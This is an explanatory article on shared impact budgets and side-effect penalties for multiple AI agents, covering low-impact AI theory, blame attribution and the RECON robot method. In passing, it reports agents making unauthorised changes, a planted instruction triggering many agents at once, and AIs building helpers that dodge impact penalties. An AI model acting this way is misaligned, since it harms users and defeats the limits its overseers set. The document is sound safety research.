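# Shared impact budgets and coordinated side-effect penalties across AI agents

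## Impact penalties, impact caps and what it means to share one

A shared impact budget is a fixed limit on the total change that several AI agents can make to the world. An AI agent here means any program that takes actions towards a task without a person approving each one, such as a warehouse robot, a trading program or a language model with access to someone's email. Most research on limiting how such agents affect their surroundings looks at one agent at a time, but many agents can each stay within a limit and still do a lot of harm together.

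### Side effects and impact

In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. Its objective gives everything else in the room a value of zero, so even a tiny gain in speed outweighs the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible side effect in advance.

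Language model agents also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that reached the requested goal, so checking whether the task was completed is a poor way to detect the damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or corrupts data along the way, and the user assumes all is well because the task is finished.

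Impact is broader than side effects. It is the size of an agent's effect on the world, under a stated measure and relative to a stated baseline. Moving the box also counts as impact, and an agent with no impact would be useless. Impact measures rest on the hope that "change less" is easier to specify than a full list of what people would mind losing.

### The penalised objective and its baseline

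Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea its simplest form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task utility, the score for doing the job, and R is the measured impact. The penalty strength μ is the number of points subtracted from the task score for each unit of impact. The agent picks whatever makes U largest. An impact penalty is an amount, like μR, subtracted from an agent's objective in proportion to its impact.

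In an invented scoring of the vase example, the straight route earns u = 10 for its speed but breaks the vase, with R = 4, while the detour earns u = 8 with R = 0. At μ = 1, u − μR is 6 for the straight route and 8 for the detour, so the vase survives. At μ = 0.25, the straight route comes to 9 and the vase breaks. The preferred route changes at μ = 0.5. If speed becomes so valuable that the straight route earns u = 100, μ = 1 no longer protects the vase. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein want a ceiling on u that the agent can get close to fairly easily, and no ceiling on R.

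R also needs a baseline to compare the world with. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To define this world precisely, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. R then compares the world given that the signal arrived with the world given that it did not. In one version, they describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and set R to the largest change that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of their values.

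Every baseline in the literature has faults. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the main candidates. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent is penalized for every later change, including changes made by other people and machines, and so has a reason to block or reverse them. A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. In the standard example, the agent lifts a vase off a conveyor belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back because it fell in the baseline world. Comparing each action with doing nothing from then on removes the reason to put the vase back. But when a car is entering a bend, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent's actions are compared with a baseline that includes the crash.

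When there are several agents, adding up their separate R values does not generally give their joint impact. In a do-nothing baseline, only one agent does nothing while the others carry on, so its R measures only the difference it makes given what the others do. Suppose two agents have the same job, and each would finish it if the other stopped. Measured against its own inaction, each has almost no impact because the job would get done anyway, yet the job and all its side effects still happen. The sum can also be wrong because of how effects combine. For example, two contributions that change little separately can together deflect an asteroid.

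The single-agent literature took shape within about five years. Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among practical research problems in 2016, a year after Armstrong and Levinstein's paper. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes two later proposals. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states of the world an agent's actions put out of reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues then proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Researchers have since extended the approach from small simulated worlds to language model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a penalty whose strength adjusts after each action to hold the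 long-run rate of bad outcomes at a chosen target.

### An agent can pay a penalty but cannot exceed a cap

Amodei and colleagues mentioned two options, giving the agent a preference for low-impact ways of reaching its goal or giving it a limited "budget" of impact. An agent under a penalty will still take a high-impact action if it gains enough from it, whereas a cap rules the action out. With a cap of 3 on R, the straight route through the vase (R = 4) is unavailable whether it scores 10 or 100. An impact budget is a cap on the running total of impact over a stated period.

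*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measures the effect of a penalty. Language model agents working for different teams could grant each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. With a penalty on harmful favours, the share of trap favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. The drop in harm is a real improvement, but the 24.1% rate resulted from the size of the penalty, and nobody had set it as a target.

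Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that tuning the penalty weight μ could produce every desired level of impact. They suggested starting with μ so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it step by step, but the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then, at the next one, skip the useful range and become dangerous. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, work through a small problem in which this kind of jump happens. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If cos x is read as work left undone and sin x as impact, with the limit set at 0.5, the right answer is x = π/6, which uses the whole allowance and leaves about 0.87 of the work undone. If the limit is replaced by a penalty of c times sin x, the best choice for every c below 1 is π/2, which completes all the work but has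 an impact of 1, twice the limit. For every c above 1 the best choice is 0, with no impact and no work done. The two extremes tie at c = 1, so no value of c gives the right answer.

The trouble comes from the curvature of the trade-off. If the problem is convex (roughly, if each further unit of impact achieves less than the one before), a correct penalty per unit of impact exists, but somebody still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues add an argument about accountability, which I expect to matter more as the number of agents grows.

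Lowering a penalty coefficient and raising an impact limit both relax the requirement, but the lower coefficient is easier to miss because it can look like routine tuning.

A multiplier connects impact penalties to impact caps. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty's strength can be read as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, which is the strength at which an agent that only weighs gains against penalties would stop at the cap without being forced to. Instead of guessing this strength, a designer can use a rule that raises it while total impact exceeds the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, while the total is under budget. Several agents can share one such multiplier, applied to a common measure of impact. On the cosine problem, this method reached the right answer at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tried, provided the rule had enough damping.

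An adjustable impact penalty rises only after the agents have exceeded their shared budget. Agents can make up later for blocking a corridor for a minute, but not for deleting a database in the same way. For actions like that, a check beforehand is more useful than a higher penalty afterwards.

### Why separate limits do not limit the total

Suppose 100 units of impact a day are safe, effects simply add up, and a rule lets each agent cause 1 unit.

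| Agents | Total if each causes 1 unit | Compared with the safe total | Equal share that would keep the total at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | one tenth | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | exactly at the limit | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ten times the limit | 0.1 |

In the last row, no agent has broken its rule. A fixed penalty does no better. If a unit of impact earns an agent 5 points and incurs a penalty of 2, the thousandth agent gains the same 3 points as the first, because nothing in U = u − μR depends on how many others are making the same calculation. Armstrong and Levinstein ended their paper by warning that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact through their separate decisions. They proposed a fix but conceded that it was only a patch.

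Cutting each agent's share to 0.1 restores the limit only if whoever sets the share knows there will be a thousand agents. If the number of agents doubles, so does the total impact they are allowed. If 990 of the thousand sit idle, the ten at work may use only 1 unit between them, even though 100 would have been safe.

Averages can also mislead here. Suppose each of the thousand agents has an independent 5% chance of causing its 1 unit of impact on a given day. The expected total is 50, and the chance of passing the limit of 100 is negligible, since it is about seven standard deviations away. But if one message prompts all the agents to take the same action, the total reaches 1,000 within minutes, even though the agents and the rule are unchanged. Such a message is a shared trigger. In the logged test runs that *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) analysed, a single planted instruction typically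 led most of the agents that encountered it to take the same outward action.

### Ways to limit a total

The direct remedy is to have the agents share one impact budget and to enforce it. Each action has a charge, the amount of the budget it uses. Each agent may hold a quota, a part of the budget set aside for it, or all the agents may draw on a common pool. A single ledger keeps a running account of what they have all used. Whoever keeps the ledger can check whether the next action would exceed the budget and, if so, refuse it before it takes effect.

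A designer can also let the agents act freely and make the penalty depend on load, which is how heavily all of them together are using a resource at that moment. The penalty for entering a corridor is then small when it is empty and large when it is crowded. This needs no quotas and adapts when agents come and go, but it doesn't cap total impact, because an agent can still gain by acting whenever its reward outweighs the penalty.

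The third approach is a developer-level cap, which limits the combined activity of every running copy of one developer's model. A cap at this level is useful because copies of a model are likely to react alike to a shared trigger, and their developer may be the only party able to see that a thousand customers' agents have all begun doing the same thing.

Whichever approach a designer takes, four questions decide how much the limit is worth.

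- What is counted? Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that pays a penalty on the mass of its waste. Its controller may settle on a reaction with little waste, most of it toxic. A shared budget in the wrong unit would spread that mistake to every agent that draws on it.
- How is it divided? Equal quotas are simple and leave unused allowance stranded with idle agents. A common pool wastes less, but a few fast agents can empty it before the rest begin.
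- What stops an agent at the limit? It may be a price, a program that blocks the action, or only an instruction that the agent has so far followed.
- Who keeps the account? This is the budget holder: the person, organisation or program that records the spending and can refuse an action. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, separate deployments by how much common governance the agents have. Where one organisation governs them all, it can reach every agent and could keep the ledger itself. Organisations that share a platform have to agree on rules first. On the open internet there is no central authority, and so no obvious candidate for the job.

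## Two low-impact AIs that together deflect an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which two AIs each have a low impact but are meant to have an enormous one together. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if someone knew where to aim. A single low-impact AI would not give the answer, because saving the planet changes almost everything that happens afterwards. The designers therefore ask one AI, Alice, for the laser's x-coordinate and another, Bob, for the y-coordinate.

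### Why each coordinate counts as low impact

Alice's objective gives the same score to every outcome in which Bob is on, so only the possibility that Bob is off can affect its choice. Even if Alice is 99.9% sure that Bob is on, it acts as if Bob were off. It aims to output the correct x-coordinate and otherwise leave things as they are. Bob's objective is the same with the roles swapped.

We can illustrate the effect on the penalised objective U = u − μR with invented numbers. Suppose a random coordinate has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and an AI that is off or silent leaves its coordinate to chance. Alice scores u = 1 for the right x-coordinate, μ is 100, and R is the change in the probability that the laser hits.

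1. With Bob off, the y-coordinate is random. The right x-coordinate raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand, so R is about 0.001.
2. U is then about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Silence would score 0, so Alice sends the coordinate.
3. Bob's calculation comes out the same way, and Bob sends the right y-coordinate.
4. Both AIs are in fact on, and the laser hits. Together they have raised the chance of a hit from one in a million to certainty, about 500 times the sum of the two impacts they counted.

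If Alice had taken Bob into account, its coordinate would have raised the chance of deflection from one in a thousand to certainty. R would have been 0.999 and U about −99, so Alice would have stayed silent. The deflection happens only because each AI leaves the other out of its calculation.

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the penalty still guards against everything else. If Alice escaped from its box or hid something dangerous in the coordinates, the world would change a great deal even with Bob off, so the full penalty would apply.

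### How the arrangement can fail

The scheme does not work for robots that can move around and see each other. A robot Alice would have to keep acting as if Bob were off while watching Bob turn the laser. To reconcile these, it would need an elaborate explanation, perhaps that its camera is faulty or that a person is controlling Bob's arm remotely. Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become undefined then, and probably not to be low impact. This rules out many of the agents that people would want to put under a shared limit, such as warehouse robots that meet in corridors and office agents that read files other agents have just changed.

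Alice falsely believes that Bob is off, and so also expects that the laser will almost certainly miss and the asteroid will strike. Any action whose consequences would arrive after the strike therefore looks harmless. An early critic of the idea gave the example of a Ponzi scheme to pay for more computing hardware, sold only to people who would not ask for their money back before the asteroid arrived.

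Armstrong also warned that Alice might deliver its coordinate by building a helper, such as a robot, and that Alice's objective does not determine what the helper does when Bob is on. A robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something terrible if Bob is on would fully satisfy that objective. The paper gives a similar example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. The rule looks contrived, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to tell contrived rules from natural ones. Armstrong tentatively suggested asking whether a much more intelligent observer, watching Alice's output, could work out that the output depended on whether Bob was on. If not, the helper probably behaves the same way in both cases, and so behaves safely.

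Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), objected that an AI left to work out the physics itself might find a "correct" coordinate that affects the world through a mechanism nobody intended. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can use a system that only does mathematics instead of Alice and Bob.

### Indifference does not limit the total

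To prevent an unwanted large joint impact, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Armstrong (2010) had already described indifference in *Utility indifference*, which imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to seize the detonator, but an AI that did not care about the explosion would not.

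Indifference removes any motive for low-impact AIs to recruit one another or to leave the damaging part of a job to another. But the laser hits the asteroid because of this same indifference, so it cannot be a general limit on joint impact.

Suppose a hundred agents each plan to release water into a river. Each release raises the level by 1 centimetre, and the river floods if it rises by 50. An agent that takes the others into account will not release its water once the river has risen 49 centimetres, because its release would cause the flood. Indifferent agents each calculate the effect of 1 centimetre on a river that no other agent has touched, so all hundred release their water and the river floods. The patch makes things worse here because it removes the calculation that would have stopped the fiftieth agent.

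The patch helps when two agents have the same job and either would finish it alone. Each now assumes the other is off, so each counts the whole job and all its side effects instead of almost nothing. Their figures add up to twice the real total, which at least errs on the safe side.

Indifference therefore limits joint impact to the sum of the separate impacts only if the agents' effects overlap or add. Even then, the sum grows with each added agent.

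### Turner's requirement

In 2018, Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, described the missing property: under a good formulation of low impact, several interacting agents would together have no more impact than the sum of their budgets.

In Turner's design, a budget is N units of impact, where one unit is the impact of a tiny reference action such as making one paperclip. The agent divides its plan's total impact by this budget and subtracts the result from a task score between 0 and 1. A plan that exceeds the budget therefore scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, so this penalty works as a cap.

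Write I(S) for the impact when only the agents in group S act, and Bᵢ for the budget of agent i. The requirement is then:

If I({i}) ≤ Bᵢ for every agent i, then I({1, …, n}) ≤ B₁ + … + Bₙ

Turner offered this as something a good measure should achieve, but did not prove that attainable utility preservation achieves it. It can fail when harm is the product of two agents' actions. For example, a tank of toxic waste might have a drain with two valves in a row, each controlled by a different agent. Let x = 1 if the first agent opens its valve and 0 otherwise, define y the same way for the second agent, and let harm = x × y. The harm is 1 × 0 = 0 if only one agent opens its valve and 1 × 1 = 1 if both do. With budgets of 0.1 each, both agents pass when tested separately, but together they cause five times as much harm as their combined budget of 0.2 allows. Smaller budgets do not help, because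 even a budget of zero permits an action that causes no harm by itself.

A measure that counts what an action makes possible, as Turner's does, might penalize an agent for opening one valve. The size of the penalty would depend on whether the agent could then open the other valve or get someone else to do it.

### Who pays when the harm takes two agents

A budget holder with one ledger for both agents can measure the joint harm directly, but still has to decide how to charge the agents for the 1 unit. One rule charges each agent for whatever its action adds when it acts, so it charges nothing to the agent that turns its valve first and the full unit to the second. Another rule charges each agent by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if that agent alone had done nothing. Since there would have been no leak if either agent had done nothing, this rule charges both the full unit.

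The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages over the order of events. It asks what an agent would add in every possible order in which the agents could act, and charges the agent the average:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ I(S ∪ {i}) − I(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the charge to agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S act before agent i. Two agents can act in only two orders. Each agent adds 0 when it goes first and 1 when it goes second, so each agent's charge is one half.

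The rules also differ when the valves are side by side and either one alone can empty the tank. Each cell of the table lists the first mover's charge, then the second's.

| Charging rule | Leak needs both valves | Either valve is enough |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent adds when it acts | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Difference from that agent doing nothing | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

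*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies the closely related problem of how to divide blame when a team does worse than it could have done. In its setting, the Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to exactly the total blame, equal contributors get equal shares, and each agent's share depends only on what it adds and never falls when those additions grow. Blaming each agent for the full difference it could have made alone can assign the group more than the total blame. It can also assign very little blame when the agents would have had to change together to do better, much as nobody is penalized in the middle row when either valve is enough.

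Triantafyllou and colleagues show that, under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame after switching to behaviour that is at least as good for the team, even when every other agent behaves as before. Calculating the value exactly also takes a lot of computation. For 50 agents, it requires predicting the harm caused by every possible group of them, which means roughly a quadrillion predictions, most of them about events that never took place.

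To keep joint harm within a limit, it matters more that the charges cover all of the harm than that they divide it fairly. If the charges add up to at least the joint harm, and no agent's charge exceeds its budget, then the joint harm cannot exceed the sum of the budgets. Turner's requirement then follows from the arithmetic, however the measure behaves for single agents. In the table, the charges in the top and bottom rows cover the joint harm in both columns, but those in the middle row fall short when either valve alone is enough.

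Charging the full impact to the second agent to act can stop the harm before it happens. Suppose each agent has a quota of 0.6 and the leak needs both valves open. When the second agent asks to open its valve, the ledger shows a charge of 1, which exceeds its quota, so the request is refused. This rule is strict, because the agents' combined quota of 1.2 would have covered the leak. It also favours whoever acts first, and that order is accidental if a shared trigger sets both agents off at once. Splitting the charge by Shapley value would allow the leak at 0.5 each, but half the charge would fall on an agent that has already acted. If that agent opened its valve at no charge and has since used 0.3 on something else, the late charge takes its total to 0.8, which is over its quota. A budget holder could reserve 0.5 as soon as the first valve opens, but would then tie up allowance for many harms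 that never occur.

These rules all assume that the budget holder can see that two actions belong together. This is easy with valves on one pipe, but it can be harder in other cases. Suppose two AIs can both work out a yes-or-no fact H that people can't, and to people H looks like a coin toss. One AI reports H, and the other reports whether H matches the answer to some dangerous question. People learn nothing about the answer from either report alone, but anyone who has both can work it out immediately. If the budget holder assesses the two messages separately, it will deduct nothing from the budget for either.

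### Copies of an agent

An agent that can start other agents could get around its impact budget if each new agent came with its own. When a reader asked in 2018 how attainable utility preservation would treat an agent that copies itself, Turner answered that activating a new agent would incur a penalty for that agent's expected impact. The new agent's whole budget might be deducted from its creator's at once, along with the penalty for setting it up. Turner's measure ignores who is to blame, so the penalty for creating a high-impact agent should be about the same as the penalty for having that impact directly.

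If this worked exactly, it would amount to a shared budget without a central ledger. An agent with 10 units that started a copy with 4 would have at most 6 left. The original and all its descendants could never have more than 10 units between them, however many generations of copies followed.

Armstrong's 2020 follow-up, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, uses small grid worlds to show that an agent can sometimes build a helper with little or no penalty. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in a hypothetical situation, and the helper can behave harmlessly in that situation but differently in the real one, much like the robot that checks whether Bob is on. Under some versions of the penalty, the escape is only partial because the helper itself is still restricted.

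The deduction also does not apply when a person starts the copy. If a thousand customers each launch one agent, no agent has created another, so nothing is deducted from any account.

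## Robots that share one penalty for blocking a corridor

When several robots carry large shelves through a narrow warehouse corridor at once, they block the people who work there, though one robot alone would not. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study side effects like this one, which appear only when robots act together. Their method computes a single penalty for the whole team, then splits it using an algorithm called RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors). Splitting the penalty requires deciding how much blame each robot gets for harm they cause jointly.

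### From separate plans to a shared penalty

The method has four steps.

1. Each robot works out the best plan for its own task and ignores the other robots.
2. A central monitor collects the plans and computes the joint penalty for the side effects they would cause together.
3. A second central program divides this penalty among the robots according to blame.
4. Each robot plans again, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

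The robots can plan separately in step 1 because the method assumes that each robot's next state and task reward depend only on its own state and action. Planning for all of them together would be infeasible. If each robot can be in 1,000 states, two robots have a million combined states and a hundred robots have 10³⁰⁰. Only the joint penalty depends on the robots' combined behavior, and once step 3 has split it, each robot can plan alone again.

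Step 3 happens only if the joint penalty exceeds a tolerance, η. This tolerance is the method's closest equivalent to an impact budget, since the team can cause side effects up to η without any robot being penalized. Once the joint penalty exceeds η, the robots are penalized for the full amount, not just the excess. With η = 5, a joint penalty of 4.9 results in no penalty for the robots, while a joint penalty of 5.1 results in a penalty of 5.1. The monitor cannot refuse an action, so the new plans from step 4 could exceed η again. In the experiments η was zero, so the robots were penalized for any joint side effect, and the results don't show how a positive tolerance would work.

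The ordering in step 4 is strict. If a robot can reach its goal in 40 moves through the corridor or 41 moves around it, it takes the corridor, however large the penalty. The penalty matters only when two routes are equally good for the task, as if μ in the penalised objective U = u − μR were so small that μR could never outweigh a difference in u.

A designer can loosen the ordering with slack, the amount of task reward a robot may give up to reduce side effects. The usual algorithm spreads this slack over time. If a robot may lose 10 points in total and discounts each future step by a factor of 0.95, it may choose an action at most (1 − 0.95) × 10 = 0.5 points worse than the best one at each step. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe this task-first approach for single agents and warn that it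 does not suit safety-critical harm. A blocked corridor is probably mild enough for this approach, but a blocked fire exit would not be.

### Dividing the penalty by blame

A robot's blame depends on how much lower the joint penalty could have been if that robot alone had been different. The comparison changes only features that the robot controls and that cause the side effect, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Its location and everything about the other robots stay the same. Rustagi and Saisubramanian call the resulting situations counterfactual neighbours, and they use only those that the robots could reach from their starting state.

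Let R be the current joint penalty, Rᵢ the lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about by itself, and R* the largest joint penalty possible in any situation. The charge to robot i is Bᵢ:

bᵢ = ½ [R* + ε + (R − Rᵢ)]

Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

The tiny number ε (0.0001 in the experiments) is there to prevent division by zero.

In an example with two robots, R* = 10 and R = 8. Robot A could have cut the penalty to 2, while robot B could not have cut it at all. Ignoring ε, b is ½(10 + 6) = 8 for A and ½(10 + 0) = 5 for B. A's share of the penalty is therefore 8 × 8/13, or about 4.9, and B's is 8 × 5/13, or about 3.1.

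| Way of dividing the penalty | Robot A | Robot B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 4.9 | 3.1 | 8 |
| Only the difference each robot makes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal split | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The middle row is the idea behind difference rewards, an older way of sharing out a team's reward.

B is penalized because every robot's b includes half of R*, whatever the robot did. Rustagi and Saisubramanian add this constant to keep each robot's penalty from turning negative or exceeding the joint penalty. The constant also helps when no single agent could have prevented the harm. For example, if both valves are open and either one alone would empty the tank of toxic waste, penalizing each agent only for the difference it made would penalize nobody. RECON assigns each agent half the harm whether the leak needs both valves or just one, as the Shapley value does, but without examining every possible group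 of agents.

RECON's charges always add up to the whole joint penalty, as a limit on joint harm requires. Such a limit also requires a quota that no robot's charge may exceed, and RECON doesn't set one.

In a large team, the constant can put most of the penalty on robots that could have done nothing to help. Since b always lies between half of R* and all of it, the most blameworthy robot's penalty is never more than about twice the least blameworthy robot's. If 23 more robots like B join the example, A's penalty is 0.50 and the other 24 robots get 0.31 each, which adds up to 7.5 of the 8 points. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that the formula penalizes robots less if they are already doing their best, which is true, but the reduction is never more than half.

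This matters less than it would under an ordinary penalty. Because the task is ranked first, a robot choosing between routes that are equally good for the task takes the one with the lower penalty, even if the difference is small. Blame also determines which robots replan when only some can, and A is still first.

Another weakness of the charges is that they come from the robots' original plans. If every robot is charged for using one corridor and none has used a second, they may all move to the second and block that instead. Rustagi and Saisubramanian recognise that side effects may persist for this reason. Their generalised version of RECON trains a model on the original charges to predict charges in new situations. In the warehouse, the model uses the size of the shelf, the robot's progress with it, and whether the robot is in a corridor, so it can also predict a charge for taking a large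 shelf into the second corridor. A further version adds the counterfactual neighbours to the training data.

Even then, the penalty depends only on the robot's own situation. A robot with a large shelf faces the same penalty whether the corridor is full or empty, so it may take a pointless detour around an empty one.

### The eleventh robot costs less than the first

The joint penalty in the experiments grows with the logarithm of the number of robots. For a single feature value, such as carrying a large shelf, it is:

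R = β ln(αN + 1)

N is the number of robots with that feature value, β sets how serious the side effect is, and α sets how quickly the penalty responds to more robots. The full penalty is the sum of these terms over all relevant features.

With α and β both equal to 1, the penalty is 0.69 for one robot, 2.40 for ten and 2.48 for eleven. The eleventh robot adds about 0.09, an eighth as much as the first. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose this shape because a corridor with eleven robots is hardly worse than one with ten.

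The robots therefore gain nothing by spreading out over several corridors. If the monitor counts each corridor separately, ten robots in one corridor give a penalty of 2.40, five in each of two corridors give 3.58, and one in each of ten corridors gives 6.93. If it counts all the corridors together, the penalty is 2.40 however the robots are arranged. In both cases, the penalty can be reduced only by having fewer robots with large shelves in corridors at any one time.

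Crowding the robots together may be best for people on foot, since one jammed corridor leaves the other nine clear. But the formula fits poorly with the idea that a lone robot does no harm, because the first robot adds more to the penalty than any other. It would also be a bad model of the flooding river, where the early releases are harmless. *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments* (Kato, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost function that rises steeply where streams of traffic cross. Its value is 20 when 20 robots enter a junction from one direction, and 1,295 when the same 20 arrive evenly from four directions.

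The logarithm also makes the blame values more alike. If ten of 25 robots are in one corridor with large shelves, removing any one of those robots' shelves would lower the penalty by only about 0.1. With α and β still at 1, each of the ten is penalized about 3% more than a robot elsewhere in the warehouse.

### Tests in simulation and on two real robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five layouts of each. In the first, underwater robots collect chemical samples from the seabed, and the combined residue from several of them can damage coral. The second is a kitchen where a fifth of the robots clean and the rest make soup. The side effect there comes from handling food near the garbage bins. The third is the warehouse.

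They first tested teams of 25 robots, varying the share that replanned from 10% to 100% and starting with the robots that received the most blame. RECON reduced the joint penalty substantially without changing most of the robots' plans. In some cases side effects remained even when every robot replanned, because the best way of doing the tasks made them unavoidable. In larger teams, of up to 100 robots, half the robots replanned. RECON and its generalised versions had lower penalties than the other methods in all three settings.

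Two of those other methods were the difference reward, restricted to the same features as RECON, and the considerate reward, which gives each robot credit for its own task and adds a term for how the others fare. The table shows the time each method took with 100 robots and the results of a separate test with two small wheeled robots making deliveries indoors.

| Method | Seabed, minutes | Kitchen, minutes | Warehouse, minutes | Side-effect states encountered by two real robots |
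|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original separate plans | – | – | – | 40.33% |
| Considerate reward | 1.1 | 121.3 | 9.1 | 46.83% |
| Difference reward | 2.9 | 174.4 | 10.0 | 38.86% |
| RECON | 4.0 | 205.1 | 12.4 | – |
| Generalised RECON with counterfactual data | 5.7 | 288 | 19.0 | 10.33% |

Run time grew roughly linearly with the number of robots, so the method scales well. But it took more than three hours for a kitchen, which is too long if orders change every few minutes.

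The drop from 40.33% to 10.33% is large compared with the spread between runs, which was about 5 percentage points. The layout made it impossible to avoid side effects completely. Given the spread between runs, the difference reward did no better than the original plans. The considerate reward did worse, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute to each robot being less careful when the joint penalty is small.

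This test is weaker evidence for the blame formula than it looks. The 10.33% comes from the version of RECON that also learned to predict charges in new situations, so some of the gain may come from the prediction, although plain RECON, without that prediction, also beat the difference reward in simulation. According to RECON's project page, the penalty applied when one or both robots carried a box over a marked spot. A single robot could therefore cause the side effect, so the test mainly shows that the robots learned to keep off the marked spots.

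### What the monitor has to know

RECON's monitor must already have a model of which combinations of actions cause side effects and how bad each one is. Designers can build this model in, or the monitor can learn it from people's feedback. This requirement is reasonable in a warehouse with a known floor plan, but much harder to meet for agents whose work varies from day to day. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested automatic ways of tracing a failure in a team of language model agents back to its source. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Models newer than those tested, which included OpenAI's o1, may do better. The figures also concern failed tasks, which are easier to notice than side effects of successful ones.

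RECON avoids that investigation because it can calculate what would have happened if a robot had carried something else. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2025) address a harder version of the problem. They trace how one agent's action affects later events through the other agents, and use the Shapley value to divide up the effect.

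RECON also relies on each robot to accept its assigned penalty and replan, but has no way to enforce this. That is fine for a fleet with one owner, but a robot from another company could ignore its penalty and keep the faster route.

Finally, the tasks must be independent. In the model, a robot with a large shelf can block a person in a corridor but can't block another robot, because no robot's movement depends on where the others are. Real robots in a narrow corridor do get in each other's way. Rustagi and Saisubramanian leave tightly linked tasks to future work.

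### Coordinating with neighbours instead

An earlier method lets the robots negotiate. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, start from a map of which small groups of robots can cause a side effect together. In one of their examples, a team of painting robots gets a penalty of 5 if more than one enters a narrow corridor, or 10 if a person is nearby.

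At each step, a robot first rules out actions that would set back its own task by more than the slack allows. It tells its neighbours which actions are left, and the robots in each group exchange messages to find the combination with the best total score for avoiding side effects. This is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls one choice, every score depends on the choices of a few agents, and the agents look for the best overall combination without a central planner. One robot in each group keeps a table of learned scores and updates it as the penalties come in.

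Painting robots that coordinate this way can take turns in a corridor, because each one considers what its neighbours are about to do before choosing its own action. This is not possible with RECON's fixed charges. However, the robots need to communicate at every step, and the calculation becomes intractable for large problems. Choudhury and colleagues tested teams of four to seven robots, while RECON was tested with a hundred.

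The experiments also compared coordination with splitting each group's penalty equally among its members. In one task, robots push boxes across floors that make a loud noise if neighbouring robots push at the same time. With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, and the equal split removed about 50%. In a comparison of team sizes, coordinating robots used 2.6% of their slack on average, against 9.5% under the equal split. The equal split could also burden robots very unevenly. In a team of four, one robot used 21.6% of its slack and another used 0.5%.

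The largest reduction from coordination was 90%, with seven robots, but those robots used 35.9% of their slack. The researchers gave the robots generous slack in these tests, so a warehouse owner who insisted on near-perfect efficiency might see a smaller reduction.

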